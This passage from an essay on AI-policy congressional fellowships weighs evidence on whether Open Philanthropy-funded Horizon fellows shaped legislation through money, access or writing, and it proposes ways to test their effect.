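Politico showed that Open Philanthropy's money reached important offices, but not that it changed the text of a bill. The policy that critics of the funding feared most, a federal licence for advanced AI, still hasn't become law. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher would need to compare fellows who do similar jobs but whose funders have different aims. That is difficult because two of Schumer's three senators had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. Horizon has also given $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon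 Institute for Public Service*. It has therefore helped to fund both of the schemes that defenders cite as separate examples of the same practice.

Access is easier to study. Most Horizon fellows turn down at least one offer, so each year some offices don't get the fellow they chose. A researcher could compare these offices with the ones those fellows joined by counting each office's bills, amendments and hearing questions on AI over the next two years. Fellows probably choose the more powerful offices, which would bias the results, but this would still be much fairer than comparing offices that want a fellow with offices that don't. Horizon should already have the records.

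Outsiders can reach many offices without a placement. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. Wasil held more meetings that spring with almost no policy connections. But staff kept asking for a draft bill, which Wasil did not have. A fellow could have written one with them the following week.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a fellow's writing. An inexpensive trial could have congressional staff read two memos with the same facts and recommendation, one in the forum style and one in the official style, without knowing who wrote them. Researchers could then ask what the staff remembered and would tell their boss. Horizon could also give writing lessons to a random half of its new fellows early in their training, then ask all the fellows to write a short memo before the other half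 take the lessons.

The evidence weakly suggests that access matters. The Center for AI Policy had short documents and hundreds of meetings, yet very few offices accepted its edits. In Brazil, few of the mayors who missed the session clicked the link to the brief. Houed, who worked in a powerful office, thought position mattered more than ideas. None of these cases compares a fellow with a similar outsider, and money paid for the access in the first place.

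The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, so it evidently valued the work, and it kept the fellow's knowledge. But Moore said in 2023 that while two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, just under a third could.
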